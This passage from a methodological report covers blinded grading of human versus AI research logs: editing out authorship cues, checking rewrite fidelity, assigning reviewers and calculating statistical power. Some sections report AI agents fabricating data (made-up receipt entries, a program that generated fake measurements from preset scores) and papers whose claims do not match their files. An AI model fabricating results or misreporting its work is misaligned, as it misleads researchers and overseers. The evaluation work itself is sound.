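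The level of detail matters even more. At the top level, people and agents shared 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order. One level down, agents' steps matched those of people who wrote programs for the job 34.9% of the time, and those of people who didn't only 7.1% of the time. The agents wrote code for nearly everything, including logos, whereas many people used Excel or PowerPoint. A coarse log therefore hides fairly well whether a person or an agent did the work, but a research log that records only "trained the model and compared the results" also hides most of the judgment. The difference in tools may be smaller in machine-learning research, where people write code too.

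Required decision notes record researchers' reasons directly. Before each experiment, the researcher writes down the options, the choice and the reason for it. Because the researcher writes the note before seeing the result, the result can't influence the reason given. The descriptions that researchers send to TasteVal's fixed coding agent are much like these notes.

Recording work can change how it is done. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do its own coding, it did roughly three times as many training runs as it did through the coding agent, but scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to chase random variation in the practice score. Its overall efficiency was about the same, but to a reviewer grading them, the two sets of logs would have looked like the work of quite different researchers. Nobody has run this comparison on people. A person who has to list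 alternatives may well think of one they would otherwise have missed, so the notes could make human work better than normal. Requiring the same notes from the agents is fairer, but the notes may help one arm more than the other.

Thinking aloud, in which researchers voice their thoughts as they work, is the closest human counterpart to a model's written reasoning. It can record options that researchers consider but never write down. It also slows people down, and having to justify every choice aloud may make them choose more carefully. Hardly anyone would talk through the 67 hours that the median TasteVal expert worked, so a short voice memo at each decision is more realistic. Speech also needs heavier editing than notes do, because false starts and half-sentences immediately reveal to graders that the researcher is human.

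If the human arm may use an AI assistant, much of the work is already in text. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that reads the conversation between a researcher and a coding agent at the end of each session. It picks out decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction, and labels each by whether the person or the AI proposed it. It treats an AI proposal as only a suggestion until the researcher confirms it. The labels would help organisers work out whose judgment a log contains, but organisers would have to remove them before grading. The tool can't record anything the researcher doesn't type, so an idea they had on the walk home appears as an instruction, with no record of how they arrived at it.

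The best approach is probably to require a note at each decision in both arms and to save commands, outputs and computing use automatically. Organisers can also keep screen recordings to consult if a note and the saved files disagree.

### Rebuilding human logs from finished papers

Reconstruction takes much less effort, because the human work is already done. The November 2026 study *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* took 456 human "trajectories", three per paper, from 152 papers selected for oral presentation at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each trajectory is an input paired with an output, not a log of the work. The pair is the cited papers and the authors' idea, the idea and the experiment plan, or the findings and the finished paper. GPT-6 Astra extracted both halves of each pair from the published text, and human annotators checked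 them.

This yields many clear statements of the problem, the gap in earlier work, the motivation, the method and the planned experiments, all in a uniform format. Similarity to the human version was scored from 0 to 1. An agent running on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could not have been trained on the papers, averaged 0.29 for its best idea per paper, 0.36 for experiment plans and 0.65 for written papers.

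The comparison also suggested that people and agents form ideas differently. In a sample of 20, 17 of the agent's ideas mainly recombined elements of the papers it had received, and none of the human ideas did. This difference may be real, but the human ideas came from published papers, where authors use the introduction to explain how far their idea departs from earlier work. The same idea might have looked more like a recombination in a notebook from the first week.

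Reconstruction also loses the order of events. The authors may have thought of the "motivation" after seeing the results, and the "experiment plan" lists the experiments the paper reports, whether or not anyone planned them. Most importantly, reconstruction loses dead ends, because papers seldom record them.

The ICLR study did not measure this loss, but an experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of it. They asked a language model 35 questions about failed attempts, rejected alternatives and lessons learned on the RE-Bench tasks. The model scored 15.7% when given a paper-style account of the official solution and its code, and 81.4% when given a record that included failed runs by earlier agents. The experiment involved no human research, and its design almost guaranteed a large difference because the paper-style account contained no failures. Still, a reviewer given a log rebuilt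 from a published paper is in much the same position as the model given that account.

The missing dead ends can be most of the work. Across 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. The share may be quite different for humans, but their dead ends still matter because deciding when to give up on something is a large part of what the reviewers are meant to grade. *XScientist* (2026) describes a log format that keeps bugs, discarded branches and repaired branches, because the final successful experiment doesn't show whether the researcher changed the metric halfway or quietly dropped a baseline. Interviewing a paper's authors would recover some of the human dead ends, but they would be describing them from memory and would already know the outcome.

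### Format, style and conduct

Even a complete log contains authorship cues, which are features that could let a reader infer who produced it. Some of these cues are much safer for an editor to remove than others.

Format cues, such as timestamps, command syntax, file paths and typing errors, come from the tools. For example, a person doesn't write log entries every forty seconds through the night. A script can remove nearly all of these cues without changing the research content. Timestamps need a replacement, because a reviewer can't judge a decision to stop without knowing how much of the budget was left. A note such as "40% of GPU hours used" gives that information without revealing the time of day.

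Style cues such as length, hedging and a suspiciously tidy structure vary between agents as well as between agents and people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 39 computer science papers each. Claude Code's papers averaged 4,023 words and Kimi Code's 2,461. Codex phrased 28% of its titles as questions, and Kimi Code never did. An editor who learned to disguise one agent's writing would miss another's habits, so it's safer to impose the same length limits and structure on every log.

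Conduct cues come from what the researcher did, such as how fast they worked, how many experiments they ran in parallel, and how often they repeated a result. In TasteVal, researchers could ask an assistant model about the coding agent's progress. All 24 human runs used it, with a median of 28 questions. Only 69% of model runs used it, with a median of 4 questions among those that did. Zhang and colleagues' agents wrote all their experiments in Python and shell scripts, even for operating systems research, where a person might well have used C.

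An editor can safely delete a question about whether a job has stalled, since it has little to do with research judgment, but deleting repeated runs can hide the reason for a decision. Suppose a researcher repeats an experiment to measure the noise, as the strongest TasteVal experts did, and then rejects an improvement that is too small to trust. If the editor deletes the repeats because they suggest a human, the researcher will seem to have rejected the improvement for no reason. If the editor instead adds repeats to the agent's log, the reviewer will grade work that never happened.

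Parallel runs cause the same problem. When an agent starts four experiments at once, an editor could list them one after another to make the log look more human. The reviewer would then assume the agent saw the first result before choosing the second experiment, and might mark the agent down for ignoring evidence it didn't have. An editor can't remove conduct cues like this, because the conduct is what the reviewer is grading.

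Organisers can reduce the differences beforehand by restricting what both arms may do. TasteVal allowed only one experiment at a time, but Fable 5.1 often bundled training runs, which restored part of the difference. Restrictions also make the test narrower, since picking four good experiments to run side by side is a research skill too. Some reviewers will therefore guess correctly from conduct alone whether a log came from a human or an AI, however good the editing is.

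### One decision in a common form

A decision record puts each choice into the same fields, whether a human or an AI made it. Liu and colleagues use several types of record. For instance, a decision record has the choice, the alternatives and the evidence, and a dead-end record has the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. For grading, one type with six fields should be enough: situation, options, choice, reason, result and next step.

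Take again the invented task of finding out why a small language model gets worse at arithmetic after training on medical text. A human participant's note reads:

> lr not the whole story. mix some arithmatic back in, 10%? or freeze lower layers but thats more faff. → only 2 pts down!! rerun w/ another seed b4 believing it

The agent's log at the same point reads:

> 2026-10-14T03:12:07Z. Reducing the learning rate accounts for only part of the regression. I'll test two mitigations in parallel, adding 10% arithmetic data and freezing the lower layers. I ran `python train.py --mix 0.10 & python train.py --freeze 8`, and both jobs finished successfully. Arithmetic fell 2.1 points with mixing and 6.4 points with freezing. Mixing is clearly better, so I'll start the final write-up.

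Freezing layers means leaving part of the model unchanged during training. In the common form, the two entries become:

| Field | From the human note | From the agent log |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A lower learning rate reduces the damage but does not end it. 30% of GPU hours used. | A lower learning rate reduces the damage but does not end it. 30% of GPU hours used. |
| Options | Mix in 10% arithmetic; freeze the lower layers. | Mix in 10% arithmetic; freeze the lower layers. |
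| Choice | Mix in arithmetic. | Run both at the same time. |
| Reason | Freezing is more work. | Not recorded. |
| Result | Arithmetic fell by 2 points. One run. | Mixing: fell by 2 points. Freezing: fell by 6 points. One run each. |
| Next step | Repeat with another random seed before believing the result. | Considers mixing clearly better. Write up. |

The GPU figure comes from the computers' usage records. The rewritten entry omits the misspelling, timestamp, command and numbered list. It keeps "clearly" because being sure after one run each is a judgment the reviewer should see. It also keeps both conduct cues. A reviewer who knows that models seldom repeat their runs might guess correctly that a model wrote the entry, but the guess would be based on the same line that deserves the lower mark.

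The records in both logs also need the same level of detail. If every command became a record, the agent might have 400 records and the person 30. A workable rule is to write one record for each experiment started and each line of work abandoned, and to report crashed jobs and bug fixes only as a count.

### When the rewrite changes the reasoning

Converting thousands of entries by hand is expensive, so most organisers would use a language model, and language models tend to produce complete, sensible text. A model can easily turn "Freezing is more work" into "prioritised the simpler intervention in view of the limited budget". It can just as easily fill in the blank reason in the agent's record with "ran both to allow a controlled comparison", which is plausible and may be true. Such improvements should help the sparser log most, and that will usually be the human one.

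Rewriting a log can also hide misconduct. In one task of Wang and colleagues, an agent had to copy figures from scanned receipts into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the receipts, so it made up five entries and never mentioned this in its reasoning. The converter wrote the corresponding workflow step as "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed". This described the instruction instead of the action, so a reviewer reading the step would have seen competent work. Wang and colleagues report that the converter often made this mistake when agents went wrong.

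Flattening is less dramatic but probably more common. Liu and colleagues designed their format to strip out hedges, qualifiers and narrative connectives to save space for machine readers. That is sensible for their purpose but harmful for grading, because "Probably noise, though it could be the tokenizer" deserves a different mark from "noise", even if the next experiment is the same.

Merging duplicate entries in a log can erase a mistake. In one of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, an agent tried an approach after 19 minutes and abandoned it when it visibly failed. After 350 minutes, the agent had lost track of that failure and tried the same approach again. A summary that listed the dead end only once would leave out the decision to retry it, which was the worst decision in the log.

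The rewrite instructions should explicitly forbid filling in blank fields, merging repeated attempts, and strengthening or weakening expressions of confidence. The same model should rewrite the logs from both arms, using the same instructions.

The rewritten records still need a fidelity audit, in which people who won't be grading compare a random sample with the raw logs and mark anything the rewrite added, dropped, strengthened or weakened. The auditors need the saved commands and outputs as well as the written reasoning, or they would miss the invented receipts. They should also report errors separately for each arm, because errors that affect both arms equally distort the comparison less than errors in only one. If they check 60 records from an arm and find no serious change, the true rate of serious changes could still be as high as about 3/60, or 5%, at 95% confidence. Even with an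 average pass rate above 90%, like that of Wang and colleagues, the rewrites could still contain a few changes that decide a grade.

The other check is to have a sample of logs graded in both forms, by different reviewers so that nobody remembers the first version. If $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{H}$ are the average grades of the AI and human logs, the rewrite has shifted the comparison by

$$D = (\bar{A}_{\text{new}} - \bar{A}_{\text{raw}}) - (\bar{H}_{\text{new}} - \bar{H}_{\text{raw}})$$

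Suppose the rewrite raises the human average from 3.0 to 3.6 and the AI average from 3.2 to 3.3. Then $D$ is 0.1 − 0.6, or −0.5. The agents lead by 0.2 in raw form and trail by 0.3 in the common form, so the rewrite reverses the ranking of the two arms.

A large $D$ doesn't prove that the rewrite is at fault, because reviewers of raw logs can see who wrote them and the label effect may account for part of the shift. To help separate the two effects, the editor can make an intermediate version by sorting the original sentences into the six fields and removing the format cues, without changing any other wording. If grades differ between this version and the full rewrite, the new wording is the more likely cause, though style cues left in the intermediate version may still contribute.

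### Letting reviewers see the code and results

A log can accurately record a false claim, so someone has to compare the log with the files behind it. ResearchArena, the setup Zhang and colleagues used to produce their 117 papers, shows how much this comparison can reveal. An automated reviewer first scored each paper from 0 to 10 based on the manuscript alone. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and result files. The research team also inspected each paper and its files by hand.

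| | Manuscript only | With code and logs | Change | Papers that did not match their files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | −0.85 | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | −0.42 | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | −0.86 | 77% |

Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. Grades were lower by half a point or more when reviewers saw the files, but the files may not be the cause, because the reviewers changed as well as the material. The three agents also differed in strictness. Codex gave an average grade of 2.89, while Kimi Code gave 5.69. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer with access to the files, all three averages would have been higher than the manuscript-only scores. A proper test would give the files to a random half of the same reviewers.

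The manual inspection is better evidence. One paper by Claude Code claimed results on 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20. In a paper by Kimi Code, the program contained the desired scores from the start and produced "measurements" by adding random variation to them. No one could have discovered this from the manuscript alone. Inspecting the files is still necessary, although the rates in the table are probably out of date because the agents ran on models from early 2026 or before.

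Written plans also helped the inspection. Each agent had to save its experiment plan before starting, so Zhang and colleagues could look for experiments that the agent had planned but never ran, or ran differently. They found such mismatches in 18% of Claude Code's papers, 21% of Codex's and 33% of Kimi Code's. This is a good reason to keep decision notes in both arms.

ResearchArena also didn't review human papers with their code and logs. Its automated reviewer scored 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Accepted papers averaged 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, so Claude Code's 5.45 looked competitive. The human scores might have dropped too if the reviewer had seen the code and logs, since human researchers also report numbers that don't match their files.

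Giving reviewers the raw files in a blinded study would undo much of the editing, because code comments, file names and folder structure contain format and style cues. Separate checkers could instead take the raw files from both arms, compare every reported number with the saved output, and add a line to the record, such as "matches the output file" or "no such run found". The reviewers would then know which results to trust without seeing the code.

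## Assigning logs to reviewers and estimating the gap

Assigning logs to reviewers carelessly can create a gap in average grades between the human and AI arms even when the work is equally good. This can happen if the strictest reviewer gets mostly AI logs, or if everyone reads the human logs first and the AI logs when tired. Organisers can prevent most of this by assigning logs at random before anyone starts reading.

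A hypothetical study has eight tasks, each with three human logs and three AI logs, so there are 24 logs per arm. Three reviewers grade each log on a scale from 1 to 6.

### Building each reviewer's pile

Reviewers have to understand the tasks they grade, so the organisers first sort reviewers by field and then assign them to tasks at random within each field. In the invented study, 12 reviewers form four groups of three, and each group reads all the logs on two tasks. Each reviewer reads 12 logs, six from each arm, and a program randomises the order separately for each person.

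Each reviewer needs a balanced mix of logs from both arms, so that a strict reviewer lowers both averages equally. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) did this for consultations on simulated cases. Two of four blinded raters scored each consultation, and the researchers fixed the assignments in advance to balance the AI and human work each rater received. The raters didn't see one another's scores. The researchers also checked whether the AI's lead depended on any single rater. A log study should include this check because it will have few reviewers.

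The logs are in random order because reviewers' standards change as they grade. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) used a medical exam in which examiners scored videos of students in between live candidates. Some examiners saw a given video early in the session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 points when they came early and 18.6 when they came late, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Yeates and colleagues also cite an earlier exam in which examiners grew stricter over time and another in which they grew more lenient, so a fixed correction for tiredness wouldn't work.

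The logs a reviewer has just read can also affect the next grade. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* distinguishes contrast effects, where an essay looks better after a weak one, from assimilation effects, where a weak essay lowers the next one's grade. Three earlier experiments with medical examiners typically found contrast effects of about 0.6 standard deviations, but Yeates and colleagues found none in their exam. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) describes a 1988 experiment in which people rated 15 document descriptions. Those who saw the most relevant ones first tended to underrate them, presumably to save the top marks for something better.

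Organisers also have to decide what to tell reviewers about the mix of human and AI logs. METR told the maintainers in its code review that some of the patches came from humans, but not which ones. That seems about right for a log study too. Reviewers who hear nothing may assume that AI wrote every log, since the study is about AI. But if they know that exactly six of their 12 logs are human, then once they feel sure that agents wrote six, they will assume that people wrote the rest.

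Collecting two AI logs on half of the tasks and four on the other half would prevent this counting. The total stays at 24, and the variance of the estimated gap rises by only about 6%. The organisers can then truthfully tell reviewers that every pile contains both kinds of log in varying numbers.

### Reading several logs on the same task

A reviewer who reads six logs on one task learns how much a competent researcher can do in the time. They also notice when the other five researchers avoided a fault that had looked like the result of a tight deadline. According to *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, assessors tend to judge a performance against others they have seen rather than against a fixed standard. Reviewers will compare logs whatever they are assigned, so it is better if those logs are attempts at the same task.

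But the reviewer also learns the answer from earlier logs. In the invented arithmetic task, a reviewer who has just read that mixing in old material fixes the problem may think the next researcher foolish for spending ten hours on the learning rate, even though that was a sensible place to start. The reviewer has none of this hindsight when grading the first log on each task, but a lot by the sixth.

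METR had its maintainers review patches in waves, each with at most one attempt at any issue, and tested whether they became harsher as they saw more attempts at the same issue. The acceptance rate rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave (standard error 3.7). This is no sign of an order effect, but a fall of almost 6 points per wave is also consistent with the data. A maintainer also has less to learn from another attempt at a small bug than a reviewer has from another attempt at an open research question.

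Having reviewers read the logs in random order spreads hindsight over the human and AI arms but adds noise. Briefing all reviewers on each task before they start, including anything already known about the answer, reduces the noise because they then read every log with similar hindsight. Showing each log in stages, so that reviewers grade a decision before they see its result, also reduces the noise. It gets closer to measuring research judgment, since it stops reviewers from rewarding lucky guesses, but it makes reading slower.

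The analysts can also compare the gap among the logs that reviewers read first on each task with the gap among the logs they read later. Only 24 of the 144 readings in the invented study would be first readings, so this check would detect only a large difference.

### Grades, rankings and pairwise choices

Reviewers can give each log an absolute grade, rank several logs on a task, or choose the better of two. Only absolute grades can show whether both arms are good or both are poor, but two reviewers may give the same log different grades because one is stricter.

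Comparisons avoid that problem. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts also agreed more when choosing between pairs of paintings than when scoring them, especially about overall quality and mood. The advantage was smallest for colour. Research judgment is a vague criterion too, so comparisons might also help there. But a reviewer comparing two research logs has to remember the first through hours of reading the second, whereas a painting takes only moments to look at.

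Comparisons also tend to cost more, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out. In *GDPval* (2025), a test that compares AI and human work from many occupations, each blinded comparison took experts over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%, and Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, put expert agreement on pairs of AI safety proposals at 77%. With that much noise, a study needs many comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the rule

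$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of choices and $\delta$ is how far the true win rate is from 50%. If AI logs win 56% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.06 and the study needs about 731 choices. The 144 readings of the invented study would make 72 separate pairs, enough to detect a win rate of about 69% or more. Even that is optimistic, because the rule treats every choice as independent, and three reviewers judging the same pair are not giving three independent pieces of evidence about the arms.

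It is probably best to collect both grades and rankings. Reviewers would grade each log when they finish it, then rank all the logs on a task after the last one. Ranking takes only a few extra minutes, and a reviewer who ranks six logs, three from each arm, compares nine human–AI pairs. The grades would supply the main estimate. If the rankings favored the other arm, the analysts would know that the result depended on how reviewers used the grading scale.

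### How experts ranked agent runs in a replication study

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026) shows what to expect when experts rank complete logs. The company Inherent trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce results from published papers. The team removed one figure from a paper, and the agent had an hour and part of a GPU to rebuild it by running its own experiments. Experts then ranked three or six runs on the same figure without knowing which agent had produced each run. They had the transcripts, the code and the original figure.

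Before ranking, the experts had to explain what the original figure showed and suggest a correct way to reproduce it, which gave them their own standard for comparing the agents' choices. They then had to cite something specific to justify each run's rank. The experts had a PhD or were working on one, and the team preferred people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The team paid £150 per task, plus a £125 bonus after the fifth task and another after the eighth, so someone who did eight tasks earned £1,450. The 117 rankings cost at least £17,550.

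Agreement between experts was low. In the larger part of the study, 19 experts produced 76 rankings of six runs each. The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Pairs of experts averaged 0.30, which means they put two runs in the same order about 65% of the time. An AI judge with a marking guide for each task produced rankings that were much more consistent with each other (0.66) but hardly matched the experts' rankings (0.19).

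The 0.30 may be unusually low, because the team chose tasks on which two AI judges disagreed. But it kept only tasks whose runs had widely spread scores, which should make ranking easier. The runs were also short, and the experts had the right answer in front of them. Experts may well agree even less about open-ended projects that last several days.

In the other part of the study, 11 experts ranked Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in 71% of 41 rankings. But the team had selected only runs in which its AI judge already put Faraday well ahead. The team acknowledges that these rankings therefore can't show which of the agents experts prefer on average. A study that graded only the most interesting human and AI logs would have the same problem.

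### A model of the grade

To estimate the gap, the analysts treat each grade as a sum:

grade = overall mean + arm effect + task + reviewer + log + error

In symbols, the grade that reviewer $r$ gives to log $l$ on task $t$ is

$$y_{rl} = \mu + \Delta x_l + \tau_t + \rho_r + \lambda_l + \varepsilon_{rl}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $x_l$ is ½ for an AI log and −½ for a human log, so $\Delta$ is the gap between the arms. The term $\tau_t$ is positive for tasks that tend to get high grades, $\rho_r$ is the reviewer's leniency, and $\lambda_l$ is how much better the log is than others from the same arm on the same task. The error $\varepsilon_{rl}$ covers everything else, such as the reviewer's dislike of one method.

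Suppose the overall mean is 3.2 and $\Delta$ is −0.6. An AI log then starts from 2.9. If the task is hard (−0.4), the reviewer lenient (+0.5), the log better than most (+0.2) and the reviewer in a bad mood (−0.2), the grade is 3.0. We can learn very little about agents from this grade alone. The analysts can separate these effects only because other reviewers grade the same log and the same reviewer grades other logs.

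Analysts usually estimate the gap with a mixed-effects model, which treats the reviewers and logs in the study as samples from larger populations. *ScholarEval* (2025) used one for expert ratings of research ideas because some experts rate consistently higher or lower than others. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) explains that averaging over reviewers or logs and then running an ordinary t-test risks many false positives. A properly modelled study usually needs more raters. When the analysis in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took account of how each rater behaved across items, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20 on one dataset and from 40 to 100 on another.

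The gap between the arms may also be bigger for some reviewers than for others, and agents may do well on some tasks and badly on others. A fuller model replaces $\Delta$ with $\Delta + u_r + v_t$, where $u_r$ and $v_t$ are the departures from $\Delta$ for reviewer $r$ and task $t$.

### Why runs of one model are not a sample of AI

The 24 human logs might come from 24 people, while the 24 AI logs might all come from one model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that answers from one version of a model share the same parameters and training history. Counting them as separate participants makes the sample look larger than it is and the confidence intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication and recommends treating results from very few models as describing only those models.

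How much this hurts depends on the question. If a laboratory wants to know how one particular agent compares with researchers, 24 runs of that agent are 24 useful observations. For a claim about AI agents in general, the number of independent logs they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)c}$$

where $n$ is the number of AI logs, $m$ the number of runs per model, and $c$ the share of the variation between AI logs that comes from differences between models. Suppose models differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and runs of one model with a standard deviation of 0.6. Then $c$ is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.36), or 0.41. The 24 runs of one model are worth only 2.3 independent logs, while six runs of each of four models are worth 7.9.

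Even 7.9 is probably too high, because different models aren't fully independent either, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes. Developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. When Kirgis and colleagues gave their TabPFN question to another company's model in a different framework, most of the same failures recurred.

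The same formula applies to human researchers. If eight of them each produced three logs, the human arm would contain fewer than 24 independent observations.

### How many logs and how many reviewers

Every number in this worked example is illustrative. Suppose the logs from one arm on one task differ in quality with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the grades that different reviewers give to one log have a standard deviation of 0.9. With 24 logs per arm and three reviewers per log, the standard error of the gap is

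$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{24}\left(0.6^2 + \frac{0.9^2}{3}\right)} \approx 0.23$$

The smallest gap that the study could detect with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.64 points. If the true gap were that size, about four in five such studies would find a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. The study would almost certainly detect a gap of 2.5 points, but it would miss a gap of 0.4 points more often than not.

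If three reviewers read each of the 48 logs and each reading takes four hours, the grading takes 576 expert hours. At $119 an hour, the wage that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed for their experts, this costs about $69,000, roughly a third of what Jaffe and Sherburn spent on 24 human attempts.

The assumed noise is fairly close to what the replication study found. With these standard deviations, two reviewers would rank a pair of logs from the same arm and task in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 65% for Inherent's experts.

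| Logs per arm | Reviewers per log | Reading hours | Standard error | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 288 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| 24 | 3 | 576 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 36 | 2 | 576 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 24 | 6 | 1,152 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 48 | 3 | 1,152 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 24 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.17 | 0.49 |

For the same reading time, adding logs helps more than adding reviewers. With 24 logs per arm, even an unlimited number of reviewers couldn't bring the detectable gap below 0.49, because they would all be grading the same 48 logs. Judd and colleagues show that this limit is general and depends on the effect size, the number of items and how much the items vary. But at TasteVal's prices, 24 more human logs would cost over $200,000, while doubling the number of reviewers would cost only about $69,000. Many organisers will therefore still prefer to pay for more reviewers.

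The 0.64 could be too high or too low, because it is calculated as if all disagreement between reviewers were independent noise in each grade. If half of the variance behind the 0.9 came from steady differences in strictness, balanced piles would cancel that half and the standard error would fall to 0.20. If each of the same twelve reviewers instead read logs from only one arm, the standard error would be 0.42, so balancing the piles reduces the error far more than extra reading does.

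The calculation also assumes that the gap is the same for every reviewer and every task. If the gap varied between reviewers with a standard deviation of 0.5, the smallest detectable gap would rise from 0.64 to about 0.76. The same variation between the eight tasks instead would raise it to about 0.81, and both kinds of variation together would raise it to about 0.91. Organisers who want to generalise beyond their own tasks should therefore prefer many tasks with few logs each, as long as they can find reviewers for every task.

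Studies with human raters are often too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined studies from a major language-technology conference in which people rated machine-written text. The most common design used three raters and 100 items. With typical variation, such a study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to a full point on a scale from 1 to 6. Small studies that find a statistically significant difference also tend to exaggerate it. The paper recommends simulating the whole study beforehand with plausible variation between raters and items. The organisers would need a pilot to estimate this variation for research logs.

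### Rescaling AI results by the human baseline

METR's review of code patches applied several of these ideas to much shorter work. Four open-source maintainers reviewed the patches, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The AI patches came from five models and covered 95 issues. The 47 human patches were a random half of those the projects had originally accepted for the same issues. METR deleted stray debugging files from the AI patches so that maintainers wouldn't penalise them. The maintainers worked in GitHub as usual, but without automated tests. They earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

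Since the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, METR treats 68% as the practical maximum. A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%.

The adjusted score is less certain than METR's confidence intervals suggest because, as METR acknowledges, they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on only 47 human patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. For that reason alone, the adjusted score could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. There were about six AI patches for every human one, so adding human patches would have improved the comparison most.

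Dividing by 68% corrects for maintainers rejecting some good patches, but it assumes that they never accept a bad one. If they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, and $s$ is the share of the model's patches that are good, then 0.34 = 0.68$s$ + 0.10(1 − $s$), and $s$ is 41% instead of 50%.

A log study that uses grades should subtract the human average from the AI average instead of dividing by it, because the ratio depends on how the scale is numbered. If AI logs average 2.0 and human logs 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 6, the ratio is 83%. If the same scale is numbered from 0 to 5, the ratio falls to 71%, but the difference is still −0.4. Grades also keep information that an accept-or-reject verdict loses. METR's maintainers judged the human patches to be on average 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejected ones must have been close.

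METR split the scikit-learn patches at random between the project's two maintainers, and each of the other projects had only one maintainer, so the study can't show how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch. Assigning several reviewers to each log would fix this weakness. The adjusted gap between the automatic grader and the maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The gap may be larger for pytest because the agents wrote worse code for it, or because its one maintainer was harder on their code.

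## Testing whether reviewers can tell which logs come from AI

Organisers can check how well the blinding worked by counting how often reviewers correctly guess whether a human or an AI produced each log. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on complete research logs. The closest test is in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, where Jia Liu and colleagues tested reviewers on one-page research plans.

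### Eight human plans and 24 AI plans

The team started from eight real projects, including one on predicting the debris from laser machining of ceramics and one on how long the black holes at the centres of galaxies stay active. For each project, an expert supplied a title and a paragraph each on the background and the goal. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic then wrote a plan without AI. A student from outside the specific field gave the same material to mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, with a fixed prompt, and kept each model's first answer.

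Every plan had the same four headings and at most five steps, each with an estimated duration. ChatGPT corrected the spelling and grammar of the human plans, with instructions to change the content as little as possible, and the team gave all 32 plans the same layout.

Four of the paper's authors, all faculty members or senior postdocs, reviewed every plan. They first guessed whether a human or an AI had written it, then scored it from 1 to 5 on clarity, methods, resources and feasibility. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did the same task, and the team ran two more AI reviewers as checks. Nobody told the reviewers how many plans humans had written.

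| Reviewer | AI plans identified | Human plans identified | Average score, AI plans | Average score, human plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 79% | 72% | 3.51 | 3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 4.47 | 3.59 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 4.41 | 3.47 |
| Codex 5.5 Pro (scored before guessing) | 100% | 100% | 4.51 | 3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% | 4.24 | 3.72 |

The best of the four reviewers was right about 88% of the plans and the worst about 59%. Together they were right 77% of the time, only slightly better than the 75% a reviewer would have scored by writing "AI" on every plan.

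The strongest AI reviewers made no mistakes, but there were only eight human plans. A reviewer who recognises human plans 63% of the time would still get all eight right once in 40 attempts. The reviewers also had all the plans at once, so they could compare the four plans for one project and look for the odd one out. At least one human reviewer seems to have been counting, and guessed "AI" for one plan because they had "already selected two humans".

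### What gave the plans away

The human reviewers suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", had no citations, set round-number timelines, listed irrelevant tools or used machine-learning buzzwords. They suspected a person when a plan cited papers by author and year, used odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs", had a modest scope, or mentioned something only an insider would bring up, such as LiteBIRD, a planned space telescope. They often disagreed about whether a clue suggested AI or a person.

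Some of these clues were unreliable. The paper includes all four plans for a project on whether certain vector fields could have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe, and only ChatGPT's mentions LiteBIRD. The human plan was still easy to spot because it calls the project "this internship" and spreads its five steps over 12 to 16 weeks, while the AI plans take 12, 15 and 20 months. An editor could safely have deleted "internship" but not the timeline, because the reviewers were scoring whether it was realistic.

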